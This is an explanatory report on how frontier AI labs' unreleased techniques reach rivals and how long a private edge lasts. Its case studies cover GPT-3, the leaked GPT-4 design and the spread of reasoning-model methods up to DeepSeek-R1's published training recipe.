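# How unreleased frontier AI techniques reach rival labs, and how long a private edge lasts

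## What a private technique is, and the ways it can reach a rival

A frontier lab is a company, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. It usually uses a new model, or a new way of building models, internally well before anyone outside can. Delaney and Acharya (2025) wrote in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months inside the company before release, while staff test and refine them. Outsiders occasionally get access to internal models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, based its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) partly on access to the most capable internal models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had at the time.

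Rival labs work on much the same problems and often end up with the same techniques. A lab may read about a rival's technique, hire someone who built it, steal it or work it out for itself. A lab's private edge is the period in which it has a working technique or capability that no rival has. The length of that period matters to the labs and to governments that count on a national lead in AI.

### What goes into a frontier model

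A trained model is a file of numbers called weights, and anyone with the file and enough computers can run the model. Training begins with more or less random weights. The model predicts the next piece of a text, and the training software measures how wrong the prediction was and adjusts the weights to make the next one slightly better. Repeating this across a very large amount of text produces a general language model, which the lab then trains further to follow instructions and solve problems.

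AI development has three inputs: compute, data and technique. Compute is the computing power a lab uses for training, experiments and running the finished model. Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Data is the text and other material the model learns from. Technique is any method or know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a 2026 report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, uses the term "algorithmic insight" for this. Its definition covers the designs and methods of the main training run, later training, and ways of running a finished model faster or getting better answers from it. It excludes weights, raw datasets and general knowledge that is already public.

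Techniques are valuable because they let a lab get more from the same compute. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the compute a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is nearly a threefold gain each year in effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the techniques applied to it. At that average rate, a lab whose techniques are eight months out of date needs twice as much compute as a rival with current techniques to get the same result.

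Stealing a technique is therefore different from stealing a model. A thief who has a frontier model's weights file can use the model at once, and can fine-tune it (train it a little further for some purpose) without doing any research. But the file contains only that one model, so the thief falls behind again when the lab trains a better one.

A stolen technique improves every model the thief goes on to train, but it doesn't include a model to run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the first model is then trained to score well on those predictions. An adversary who had obtained the core of this method before its publication could have made each generation of language models they trained far more usable.

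A recipe helps only a lab with the chips, data and engineers to follow it, though a thief without them might still sell it to someone better equipped or use it to fix one particular weakness. Stealing weights and stealing techniques also overlap somewhat, because a model's weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make it. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, can reveal techniques in the same way.

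### The channels

A channel is a route by which a technique, or just the knowledge that it works, reaches a rival. The table lists eight. Delaney and Acharya report the incidents at OpenAI and xAI.

| Channel | Example | Must the model be out first? |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in a 2017 paper. | No |
| Bare knowledge that something works | In July 2025 OpenAI announced that a model still months from release had performed at gold-medal level in a leading mathematics competition. | No |
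| Rumour | An engineer repeats at a party what a friend at another lab is building. | No |
| Staff movement | A researcher joins a rival and remembers which experiments worked. | No |
| Accidental leak | In July 2025 a US government staffer exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. | No |
| Theft | In 2023 a hacker entered OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers design models. | No |
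| Distillation | A lab trains its own model on the answers of a rival's stronger one. | Yes, almost always |
| Independent discovery | Two labs read the same public papers, try the same next step and get the same result. | No |

Distillation is the only channel that normally has to wait for a release, because the copier needs the stronger model's outputs. In principle, an outsider who got access to an unreleased model by accident could collect its answers earlier. The other channels can all operate while the model is still private, though a release makes some of them work better. Once people can use a model, they can study its answers and time its responses to guess how it works.

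The channels also differ in how much they reveal about a technique. A full paper can contain a method that a competent team could follow. An announcement like OpenAI's contains almost no method, but a rival that was unsure whether a line of research would work learns that it worked for someone, and can move people and compute onto it. A rumour has the same effect, but leaves the rival less certain because it may be wrong.

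This makes independent discovery hard to establish. Strictly, it means that a rival arrived at the technique with no information from the first lab. A rival that starts work after an announcement and works out the method alone does not quite meet that standard, because the announcement helped it decide where to look. Outsiders usually see only that two labs have similar models, and several different channels could explain the similarity.

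### Why some techniques stay secret longer than others

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name four properties that affect how easily a technique gets out of a lab. Size is the amount of information in the technique. Access is the number of people inside the lab who need to know it for their jobs. Medium is where it is held, whether in code, documents, slides for management or only a few people's heads. Observability is how well outsiders can detect it from the system's behaviour or other external signs.

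Two further properties affect what the technique is worth to whoever obtains it. Transferability is how easily it carries over to other models, hardware or tasks. Shelf life is how long it stays valuable to the holder, and it can end when something better comes along or another lab makes the same discovery. According to the RAND paper, shelf life may range from weeks to years.

One example is the reasoning model, a language model trained to write out a long chain of working before it answers. One way to build such a model is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model tries many problems and the training software rewards it whenever an automatic check finds the answer right. The idea is simple enough to pass on in conversation, and it applies to mathematics, programming and anything else with checkable answers. Users can also see the model spend longer on a hard question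 and do better. The RAND paper gives the concept of reasoning models as an example of something outsiders easily notice and reverse-engineer. The idea will therefore probably not stay secret for long once the model is public. The engineering details may stay secret longer, because a rival who knows the idea still has to work out which problems to train on and how to keep the training stable.

A training pipeline built for one lab can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, too much for anyone to pass on in conversation. Users of the finished model see little sign of it, and a rival who obtained the code might have to rebuild much of it for different machines. These properties should keep the pipeline secret for a long time. However, many engineers need access to a system of that size, which makes a leak more likely, although each of them may know only part of it.

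Many techniques fall between these two. A subtle adjustment to training, for example, might be easy to describe in a sentence but nearly impossible to detect from the model's behaviour. The framework offers no way to weigh size against observability in such cases. Because it is based on a literature review and the judgement of 20 experts, it is a good guide to what to look for but a poor one for predicting how many months a private edge will last. It also includes the observation that a technique's importance does not seem to protect it from leaking. The transformer's attention mechanism is among the most valuable ideas in the field, but participants in the RAND workshop said that an idea like it could leak through an overheard phone call.

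### Five dates

One lab's lead over another can be measured in more than one way, because the history of a technique includes at least five dates.

1. Working internally: the first lab has the technique running and has seen that it works.
2. Known to exist outside: people at other labs learn, by announcement or otherwise, that someone has it.
3. Released: the first lab lets outsiders use a model built with it.
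4. Matched inside a rival: another lab has the technique working on its own machines.
5. Matched in a rival's release: another lab releases an equally capable model.

A technique's first internal use, its announcement and its release can be far apart. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced abilities relevant to hacking, internally for at least six weeks before the public heard of it, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. With OpenAI's mathematics model, the long gap came between the announcement and any release. A rival may also match a technique internally before it knows that another lab got there first.

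A private edge lasts from when a technique works inside one lab until a rival has matched it internally. Outsiders can instead measure the release lag, which is the time from one lab's public release to a rival's release of an equally capable model. For example, the research group Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score combined from many benchmarks. This is a release lag, so we can't tell from it when anyone had the techniques.

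The two quantities are related in a simple way. Call the time that a lab has a technique working before it releases a model the lab's holding time. Then, if the same rival is first to match the technique and first to release an equal model:

release lag = private edge + rival's holding time − first lab's holding time

Suppose a lab gets a technique working in January and releases a model in September. A rival has it working by July and releases in October. The private edge was six months, but the release lag is only one month, so commentators will say that the two labs are nearly even.

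The release lag can also overstate the private edge. Suppose instead that the first lab releases in March, two months after its success, and that the rival already had the technique working in February but is short of chips and cannot release an equal model until the following January. The release lag is ten months, although the private edge lasted only one. The first lab's lead is real, but it comes from computing power, and keeping the technique more secret would have done little to extend it.

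The formula can give a negative lag. If a lab holds a technique back for a year, a rival may discover it later but ship it sooner.

A rival might match a model's capability without the technique behind it, by using more compute or better data. The first lab would then still have its edge in the technique. Release dates alone cannot show whether a rival has it too. That takes evidence from inside the labs, such as a dated paper, a court filing or an employee's account.

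### A baseline from other industries

In *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), the economist Edwin Mansfield used data from 100 American firms to estimate how quickly rivals learn industrial secrets. Rivals had information about a firm's development decisions within about 12 to 18 months, on average. Details of what a new product or process was and how it worked generally leaked out within about a year.

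Neither figure measures how long a private edge lasts. Rivals could learn of a decision to develop something before it was clear whether it would work, and a rival that knows how a product works may still be far from making one. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* summarises a separate study of that last step, covering 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. Imitators needed on average about 65% of the innovator's cost and 70% of its time, counting from the start of their own applied research to the date of sale.

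Individual products varied widely around those averages. For about half of them, the imitator took either less than 40% of the innovator's time or longer than the innovator had taken. For about one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing. Often this was because the innovator's experience with related products had given it know-how that was not in any patent and that a newcomer could not quickly acquire.

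The answer depends heavily on which event is measured. Adams, Clemmons and Stephan (2006), in *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, measured the spread of ideas among large American companies by when one firm's publications cited another's. The most common delay was 3.3 years for scientific papers and 4.8 years for patents. These numbers do not contradict Mansfield's, because a citation records that someone has used an idea and written about it, which happens long after they first hear of it.

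Some of what Mansfield called leakage may have been deliberate trade. Schrader (1990), in *Informal Technology Transfer Between Firms*, surveyed 294 technical managers in the American steel industry and found that 83% had given technical information to people at other steel firms during the period he studied, expecting a favour in return. They tended to share when it would do their own firm little harm. If the firms in Mansfield's sample behaved the same way, his averages may mix guarded secrets with information that engineers were content to trade, and the guarded secrets may have lasted longer.

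The 1985 survey suggests that firms in ordinary manufacturing industries could expect competitors to learn what they were doing in about a year. It doesn't identify which channel the information took, and it relies on what firms knew and chose to report. The products it covered often needed new factories, and a year was a short time in those industries. In AI, a year is long enough for several generations of models, so a technique that leaked at the pace Mansfield found might be out of date before a rival could use it.

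## GPT-3 and GPT-4: how long rivals took, 2020 to 2024

In May 2020, OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (another name for weights). Training it took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. The paper gave the model's design and training settings, but OpenAI kept the weights to itself and let outsiders use the model only through an online service.

The most detailed account of how rivals caught up is Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which Ben Cottier completed at the end of 2022. Cottier spent about 500 hours on the project, consulted around 30 experts and wrote case studies of nine models, including GPT-3. Seven were "GPT-3-like", meaning they had a similar design and purpose, took at least 10²³ FLOP to train, and performed about as well or better. The other two, PanGu-alpha and GPT-NeoX-20B, were clearly weaker, but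 Cottier found them interesting for other reasons.

### When rivals matched GPT-3

DeepMind, an AI lab owned by Google's parent company, was the first rival to catch up with GPT-3. Its model Gopher finished training in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, and was clearly better than GPT-3. But DeepMind published nothing about Gopher until December 2021, so anyone going by published papers would have thought it took 19 months.

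OpenAI had also held its model back. Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 finished training in October 2019, seven months before the paper. If so, OpenAI's private edge lasted about 14 months, from October 2019 to December 2020. The formula for release lags also works for publication dates. Adding DeepMind's 12-month hold to the 14-month private edge and subtracting OpenAI's seven-month hold gives a 19-month lag between publications. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI published four months later than it needed to and DeepMind nine months later, partly because both wanted to delay wide access to a powerful model.

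The seven-month figure runs from OpenAI's publication to DeepMind's internal success. It therefore measures how fast a well-equipped rival moved once everyone knew a model like GPT-3 was possible, not a private edge or a release lag.

Cottier's other headline figure is 23 months, the time from GPT-3 to Meta's publication of OPT-175B in May 2022. OPT-175B was the first successful deliberate attempt to copy GPT-3, and Meta gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. The project took an estimated 78 days from its start to the end of training, which came about four months before publication. Meta therefore started well over a year after GPT-3 came out.

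OPT-175B was also a doubtful match for GPT-3. It scored about 2% lower on average across 14 benchmarks, just within Cottier's threshold for "equally good". In January 2023, Cottier added a note that OPT-175B was very likely significantly worse overall. By a stricter standard, outsiders waited more than 23 months to get the weights of a model as good as GPT-3.

Other companies built GPT-3-like models in between. Naver in South Korea, AI21 Labs in Israel, and Inspur and Baidu in China each announced one in 2021, as did Microsoft and Nvidia jointly. Google followed with PaLM in April 2022. Cottier was 85% confident that every publicly known model of this kind in the first two years came from a company that did machine-learning research and had more than $10 million, or from a partnership that included such a company.

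Anthropic may also have matched GPT-3 without announcing it. Some of GPT-3's creators had left OpenAI to found the company, and one commenter on Cottier's study guessed that they had an equal model by mid-2021, about six months after starting. The commenter gave no evidence beyond who the founders were. The guess is plausible because people who had built GPT-3 knew far more about the work than others could learn from the paper.

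### What held them back

Compute was the main obstacle for most organisations. Rethink Priorities estimates that an average project to build a GPT-3-like model spent 16 times as much on compute as on salaries (90% interval 3 to 81), and that GPT-3's raw training text cost only about $660,000.

EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, tried to replicate GPT-3. Copying the training settings from OpenAI's paper saved it perhaps a month, and CoreWeave, a cloud company, provided free computing. But the group got only as far as GPT-NeoX-20B, a much weaker model with 20 billion parameters, announced in February 2022. Sid Black, the model's main developer, at first told Cottier that the group probably could have replicated GPT-3 with more chips, but later put the chance at 40 to 50%.

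Black's doubt fits Cottier's second obstacle, expertise. Few people had trained models of this size, and a team without that experience would waste compute on failed runs and inefficient code. Cottier estimated that an organisation with a compute budget of about $10 million could replicate GPT-3 with four people who had two years of relevant experience between them. With $2 million, it would have needed the talent and hardware of the top three to seven labs.

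Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and machines, but Cottier thinks they lacked the insight that models like GPT-3 were so useful and that making them bigger would improve them so predictably. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told Cottier that labs like Google clearly could have built an equivalent before OpenAI did, but that it might not have been a priority. Google surpassed GPT-3 an estimated 18 months after the GPT-3 paper appeared. DeepMind was faster, partly because it was already interested. Geoffrey Irving, a researcher there, said that the lab had begun scaling up language models before the paper appeared, and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

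Among the top labs, the most important channel was simply knowing that something works. Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the factor that sped rivals up most, ahead of donated compute and free software for training large models. Much of the excitement came after the GPT-3 paper, when people with access to the model began posting demonstrations on Twitter.

The published details helped less. Cottier estimates that knowing all of a model's training settings saved a copier about 8% of the compute (90% interval 1 to 20%), and that the lack of free training code delayed Meta by about two weeks.

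These rankings are one researcher's judgement, based on a single family of models, and Cottier warns that many of the conclusions rest more on argument and intuition than on evidence. Cottier leaves out leaks and spying because they didn't seem to have played a part. Yet at least two developers at leading labs agreed, in informal conversations with Cottier, that people at other labs sometimes hear about unpublished models. Some work that looks like a response to the paper could therefore have begun earlier, after a rumour.

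### Why copying became cheaper

Training OPT-175B cost Meta far less than training GPT-3 had cost OpenAI. The table gives Rethink Priorities' estimates, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute, including experiments and failed runs | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
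| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Better chips account for most of the sevenfold fall in the cost of the final run. OpenAI used Nvidia's V100, while Meta used the newer A100, which could be up to six times as efficient for this work. Meta also seems to have kept its chips busier, at 47% of their theoretical peak speed against 21% for OpenAI, although labs may measure this differently. It also helped that Meta could build on Megatron-LM, code Nvidia had released for free that splits a large model across many chips.

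In March 2022, too late to help Meta, DeepMind published a further way to save compute. Its paper on a model called Chinchilla showed that labs had been making their models too big and training them on too little text. The compute for a training run is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, so GPT-3 took 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Cottier calculated that a model with only 15 billion parameters, trained on about 1.2 trillion tokens, should match GPT-3 with 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of the original compute.

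By January 2023 the start-up MosaicML was offering to train models of GPT-3's quality for less than $500,000, according to *The AI Brick Wall* (Patel, 2023). Patel, who writes the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, also knew of 32 companies training models that in theory should at least match GPT-3.

### If OpenAI had not published

How long would GPT-3 have stayed unmatched if OpenAI had kept quiet? Rethink Priorities estimates that another lab would have needed about six months to discover either a model with GPT-3's abilities or the scaling laws behind it, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. (Scaling laws are formulas that predict how much a model improves with more compute, data and parameters.)

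Taken literally, this result is strange, because DeepMind needed seven months even with the paper available. It makes sense if a rival would have found the scaling laws first and built the model later. Elsewhere in the study, Cottier estimates that knowing about GPT-3 sped up work at DeepMind and Google by the same six months, with the same interval. On that reading, DeepMind would have finished an equal model around June 2021, and OpenAI's private edge would have lasted about 20 months instead of 14.

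Cottier also estimated that GPT-3 came 11 months ahead of its time, a weighted average of three very different estimates. The first was 25 months, based on when the average trend in training compute would have produced a model this large. The second was two months, based on the same trend adjusted for the fact that the largest models usually run well ahead of the average. The third, 12 months, came from an offhand remark by one researcher. Cottier thought the 25-month estimate was probably too long, and without it the weighted average drops to about five months.

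These estimates suggest that secrecy would have extended OpenAI's lead by months rather than many years, but they are too imprecise to distinguish two months from 18. Cottier also could not separate the paper's effect from that of the publicity or inside information.

### GPT-4's year in front

Cottier gave a 70% chance that the leading labs would publish less in future. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and kept its design secret.

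GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. According to Epoch AI, no later model has led for even a third as long. The two scores were close, at 126.9 for Claude 3 Opus and 125.8 for GPT-4, with overlapping margins of error. Epoch calculated the ranking in retrospect, and some competing models have no score, including the version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that Google introduced two weeks before Claude 3 Opus. Google may therefore have matched GPT-4 slightly earlier.

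The 352 days measure the lag between releases. A rival can have an equal model running internally a year before outsiders hear of it, as happened with Gopher.

### The leaked design

GPT-4's design didn't stay secret for long. In January 2023, seven weeks before the release, Patel was telling paying subscribers which techniques OpenAI would use. On 20 June people on Twitter were sharing the programmer George Hotz's claim that GPT-4 combined eight models of 220 billion parameters each. Soumith Chintala, a co-creator of the AI software PyTorch, replied that he might have heard the same, and that such information "is passed around but no one wants to say it out loud".

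On 10 July, Patel and Wong (2023) gave subscribers the fullest account of the model, including OpenAI's reasons for its design, in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*. The details soon leaked onto Twitter. According to The Decoder's summary, *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023), GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about 13 trillion tokens for around $63 million. Hotz had given nearly the same total size, but he counted eight sub-models and the later report counted 16. OpenAI did not comment on Hotz's account.

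Both described a mixture of experts. In an ordinary "dense" model, every parameter is used to process every token. In a mixture of experts, a small part of the network called the router sends each token to only a few of the sub-models, or experts. With 16 experts of 111 billion parameters each and two in use at a time, only about an eighth of the expert parameters are used for a given token. This makes a model of a given size cheaper to train and to run, and Patel and Wong considered the saving in running it more important. By their calculation, a dense model with a trillion parameters could not produce text fast enough for users even on a server with eight of Nvidia's newest chips.

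Mixture of experts was almost 30 years old, and Google had already published a large language model that used it. The leak showed that OpenAI had relied on it for GPT-4, its best model, and included the model's parameter and token counts. A rival could estimate from those how much compute it needed. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, 222 billion active expert parameters and 13 trillion tokens come to 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than 50 times the compute for GPT-3.

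### Did the leak shorten GPT-4's lead?

Claude 3 Opus came out less than eight months after the July report, and a lab that already had the chips could have planned and trained a model in that time. Patel and Wong themselves called GPT-4 "replicable" and expected Google, Meta, Anthropic and several others to match it soon.

Epoch AI's scores and compute estimates for models of the period suggest that the design was not the main thing rivals lacked.

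| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 125.8 |
| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | July 2023 | 3.9 × 10²⁴ | 119.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B (Mistral) | December 2023 | 7.7 × 10²³ | 117.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | February 2024 | unknown | 126.9 |
| Qwen2-72B (Alibaba) | June 2024 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 125.4 |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 129.0 |

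The French company Mistral released a mixture-of-experts model five months after the leak. The model scored eight points lower than GPT-4 and used roughly a twenty-seventh of its compute, by an estimate that Epoch labels speculative. Meta passed GPT-4 without the leaked design. Its Llama 3.1-405B is a dense model, and it used almost twice as much compute as GPT-4.

Nesov (2024) argued in the essay *What o3 becomes by 2028* that compute and experience together had kept GPT-4 ahead. GPT-4 probably needed a cluster of about 20,000 A100 chips. A company that lacked either such a cluster or experience training mixtures of experts at that scale could not have matched it immediately for any amount of money. Meta used 16,000 of the newer H100 chips and needed more than a year.

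Compute can't be the whole explanation, though. In June 2024, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B came within half a point of GPT-4 with about a seventh of the compute. It also used less compute than Epoch's rough estimate for Claude 2, which had scored six points lower a year earlier. Developers had evidently learned to get much more from the same compute, whether through better methods, better data or training on stronger models' answers. Google had enormous computing resources throughout, but released nothing in 2023 that clearly beat GPT-4.

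The leak probably did little to shorten GPT-4's lead. The central idea was already public, and Chintala's remark suggests that well-connected researchers had heard the rest before Hotz's claim spread. The leak may still have saved some labs from testing designs that would not have worked. Claude 3 Opus, the model that ended the lead, would be the best test of the leak's effect, but its design and training compute are not public.

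## Reasoning models: from rumour to published recipe in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI's next major private technique was the reasoning model. Journalists reported on it, under the names Q* and Strawberry, for ten months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI kept the training method secret. On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a model of similar ability, along with its weights and a paper explaining how to build it.

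Counted from the first press reports instead, the wait was about 14 months. Neither figure is the length of OpenAI's private edge.

### What was already public

Most of the ingredients of reasoning models had been published by the middle of 2023. Understanding AI's *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI's Q\* project* traces the main line of work. In January 2022, Google researchers showed that language models do better on multi-step problems when the prompt gets them to write out the intermediate steps, a technique they called chain-of-thought prompting. A language model writes one token at a time, so it can use the steps it has already written to work out the next ones.

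A few months before Google's paper, OpenAI released 8,500 grade-school maths problems and a method for solving them. One model wrote 100 answers to each problem, and a second model, called a verifier, rated them and picked the best. A small model with a small verifier did about as well as a model 30 times larger without a verifier.

In May 2023 OpenAI published *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which used a verifier called a process reward model to rate each step of a solution separately. This gave better results than rating whole solutions, but the verifier was expensive to train. Software can check a final answer against an answer key, but OpenAI had to hire people to judge 800,000 individual steps.

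Stanford researchers had found a way to avoid that cost in 2022. In their method, Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), a model writes out its reasoning on many problems, and the researchers train it on the attempts that reached the right answer, so nobody has to judge the steps. Then they repeat the cycle with the improved model.

### Ten months of rumour

On 22 November 2023, just after OpenAI's board dismissed and reinstated the chief executive, Sam Altman, The Information and Reuters reported that the company had made a breakthrough called Q* ("Q star"). A source told Reuters, in a story Calcalist republished as *OpenAI scientists raised alarm on AI innovation before CEO was ousted*, that the model could solve certain maths problems if given vast computing resources, though only at the level of grade-school students. Reuters could not verify this.

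Neither story explained the method, so outsiders guessed. Understanding AI suggested that OpenAI was combining a language model with the kind of search DeepMind had used in AlphaGo, its Go-playing program. AlphaGo explored a tree of possible moves, using one neural network to propose moves and another to estimate which side was ahead. A reasoning system could similarly explore a tree of possible solution steps, using a process reward model to pick promising branches.

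This was a sensible reading of the clues. OpenAI had published the step-by-step verifier and had recently hired Noam Brown, whose poker programs relied on search. Q is also the standard symbol in reinforcement learning for the reward expected from an action. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, likewise thought Q* was probably an attempt at planning.

In July 2024, Reuters' *OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name 'Strawberry'* (2024) reported that Strawberry was the new name for Q* and involved a special way of training a model after its initial training on general text. One source compared it to STaR. How it worked was a closely held secret even inside OpenAI, but two of Reuters' sources had watched demonstrations earlier that year, and the company had been hinting to developers that much better reasoning was coming.

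With hindsight, the comparison with STaR was the best clue in any of these reports, because it pointed to a model that learned from its own correct answers. But rivals could not tell from the story how well the technique worked. On 15 July, Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) noted that OpenAI's latest product was GPT-4o, eight months after the Q* rumours, and that human reasoning was still "somewhere on the horizon".

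### What OpenAI showed and what it hid

In September, OpenAI released the model its staff had called Strawberry, as Metz (2024) reported that day. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), disclosed the general approach, which was to use large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to make better use of its chain of thought.

Two graphs showed the model's accuracy on AIME, a difficult US exam for strong high-school mathematicians. In one, accuracy rose steadily as OpenAI put more compute into reinforcement learning. In the other, it rose as the model used more compute on each answer. Both graphs plotted compute on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain required multiplying the compute. A rival could see that the method was still improving and that more compute would probably bring further gains.

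With one attempt per problem, GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the 2024 AIME problems, o1-preview solved 44.6%, and a stronger model called o1 solved 74.4%. OpenAI released o1-preview and a smaller reasoning model, o1-mini, on the day it announced these results in September, but held o1 back until 5 December. Rivals therefore saw o1's results before they could use the model.

OpenAI also published o1-preview's complete reasoning on a handful of problems. Readers could see the model try an approach, identify a mistake and start again. In the product, users got only a model-written summary of the reasoning. OpenAI said it wanted to be able to monitor unedited reasoning for signs of manipulation, and listed competitive advantage among its other considerations. Hiding the reasoning also made distillation harder, since rivals could collect only answers and summaries.

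Imitators most needed to know how OpenAI chose the training problems and how it scored the model's attempts at them, but the announcement left out both.

### A diary of outsiders guessing

*O1 Replication Journey* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) records the attempts of a group based mainly at Shanghai Jiao Tong University to work out o1's method, from the day of o1's release to 8 October. The group was not trying to match o1, which it considered extremely difficult with the information and resources it had.

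The researchers began with OpenAI's eight examples of o1's reasoning. They counted tokens and lines and found that o1 reasoned at greater length on harder problems. They also looked at word choice and found that "wait" and "alternatively" tended to mark places where the model reconsidered. Two doctoral students in mathematics then went through o1's solutions and mapped their structure.

The group concluded that it needed training examples with wrong turns and corrections in them, and considered four ways of getting them:

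- search a tree of solution steps, with a process reward model to mark the bad branches
- let a model choose for itself when to continue, backtrack or stop
- have one model reason while another criticises it
- write down how people solve problems, including their mistakes

Qin and colleagues spent most of their effort on the tree. They turned the paths through it, including the dead ends, into long written solutions and trained a model on 327 of them. The model scored about eight points higher on a set of 500 maths problems than one trained only on direct solutions. They believed they had found the most crucial component of o1's technology. Their solutions resembled o1's reasoning and did help, but the model was still imitating examples they had written.

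By 22 November the group had found an easier method, described in the second part of *O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024). They collected tens of thousands of long solutions from OpenAI's o1 models and used them to train Qwen2.5-Math-72B, an open-weight maths model from Alibaba. They noted that collecting the solutions took careful prompting, because OpenAI restricted access to the raw reasoning. The trained model solved 13 of 30 AIME problems, against 12 for o1-preview and 21 for o1-mini.

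A difference of one problem in 30 could easily be luck, so "about equal to o1-preview" is a fairer description than the "surpassing" in the paper's title. Still, a university group had copied much of the released model's mathematical ability in ten weeks without knowing how OpenAI trained it. Huang and colleagues also warned that undisclosed distillation was widespread among the groups then announcing o1 replications, but did not show which groups had done it.

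### The rivals' releases

| Date | Model | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek's R1-Lite-Preview | 69 |
| 28 November 2024 | Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview | 77 |
| 19 December 2024 | Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 98 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 | 130 |
| 17 February 2025 | xAI's Grok 3, with a reasoning mode | 158 |
| 24 February 2025 | Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 165 |

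The release lag depends on which models one compares. R1-Lite-Preview came out 69 days after o1-preview and, according to DeepSeek, matched it on competition mathematics, though that is only one skill. R1 is a better match for the full o1 and came out 46 days after it. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, compared with the 74.4% that OpenAI had announced for o1 in September.

The 130 days therefore measure how long the public waited, after seeing a reasoning model, for one with open weights and a published recipe. Anyone who wanted to build a reasoning model could then start from R1's paper instead of guessing.

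### The recipe

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models. R1-Zero learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, and R1 went through further stages to make it more useful. Both started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a large general model trained to predict text but not to follow instructions.

R1-Zero's training repeated these steps:

1. The software picks 32 problems that a program can check, such as maths problems with known answers or programming tasks with tests.
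2. The model writes 16 answers to each problem, setting out its reasoning before the final result. It chooses its words partly at random, so the answers differ.
3. A program checks each answer. In mathematics, a correct result earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The model also earns a reward for putting its reasoning in the required place.
4. The software compares each answer with the others to the same problem and calculates its "advantage".
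5. The software adjusts the model's weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

The formula in step 4 is:

advantage = (reward for this answer − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

For example, suppose the model writes eight answers to a problem and gets two right. If all eight have the required layout, the layout reward is the same for each and cancels out. That leaves two rewards of 1 and six of 0, with an average of 0.25. The variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) ÷ 8 = 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.433.

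- Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73.
- Each wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58.

Rarer results, good or bad, have a larger effect, so the update pushes the model strongly towards each of the two successes and weakly away from each of the six failures. With seven right answers out of eight, each right answer gets +0.38 and the single wrong one gets −2.65.

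If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, each reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the comparison. The training set therefore has to include problems that the base model can solve sometimes but not always.

The training also limits how far the model can change. It caps the credit for making an answer more likely in a single update, and it penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy. DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps.

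DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers, and its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, although no reward depended on length, and at one point it suddenly began to use the word "wait" far more often as it rechecked its work. Qin and colleagues had tried to write these same habits into their examples by hand.

DeepSeek's algorithm is called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The older standard, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), usually needs a second model of about the same size to predict how well a half-finished answer will turn out. That prediction is especially hard for long reasoning, because the model may later reverse what it has written. GRPO instead uses the average score of a group of answers to the same question, which saves memory and compute. But carefully tuned PPO came close to GRPO when DeepSeek compared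 them on a smaller model, so GRPO was probably not essential.

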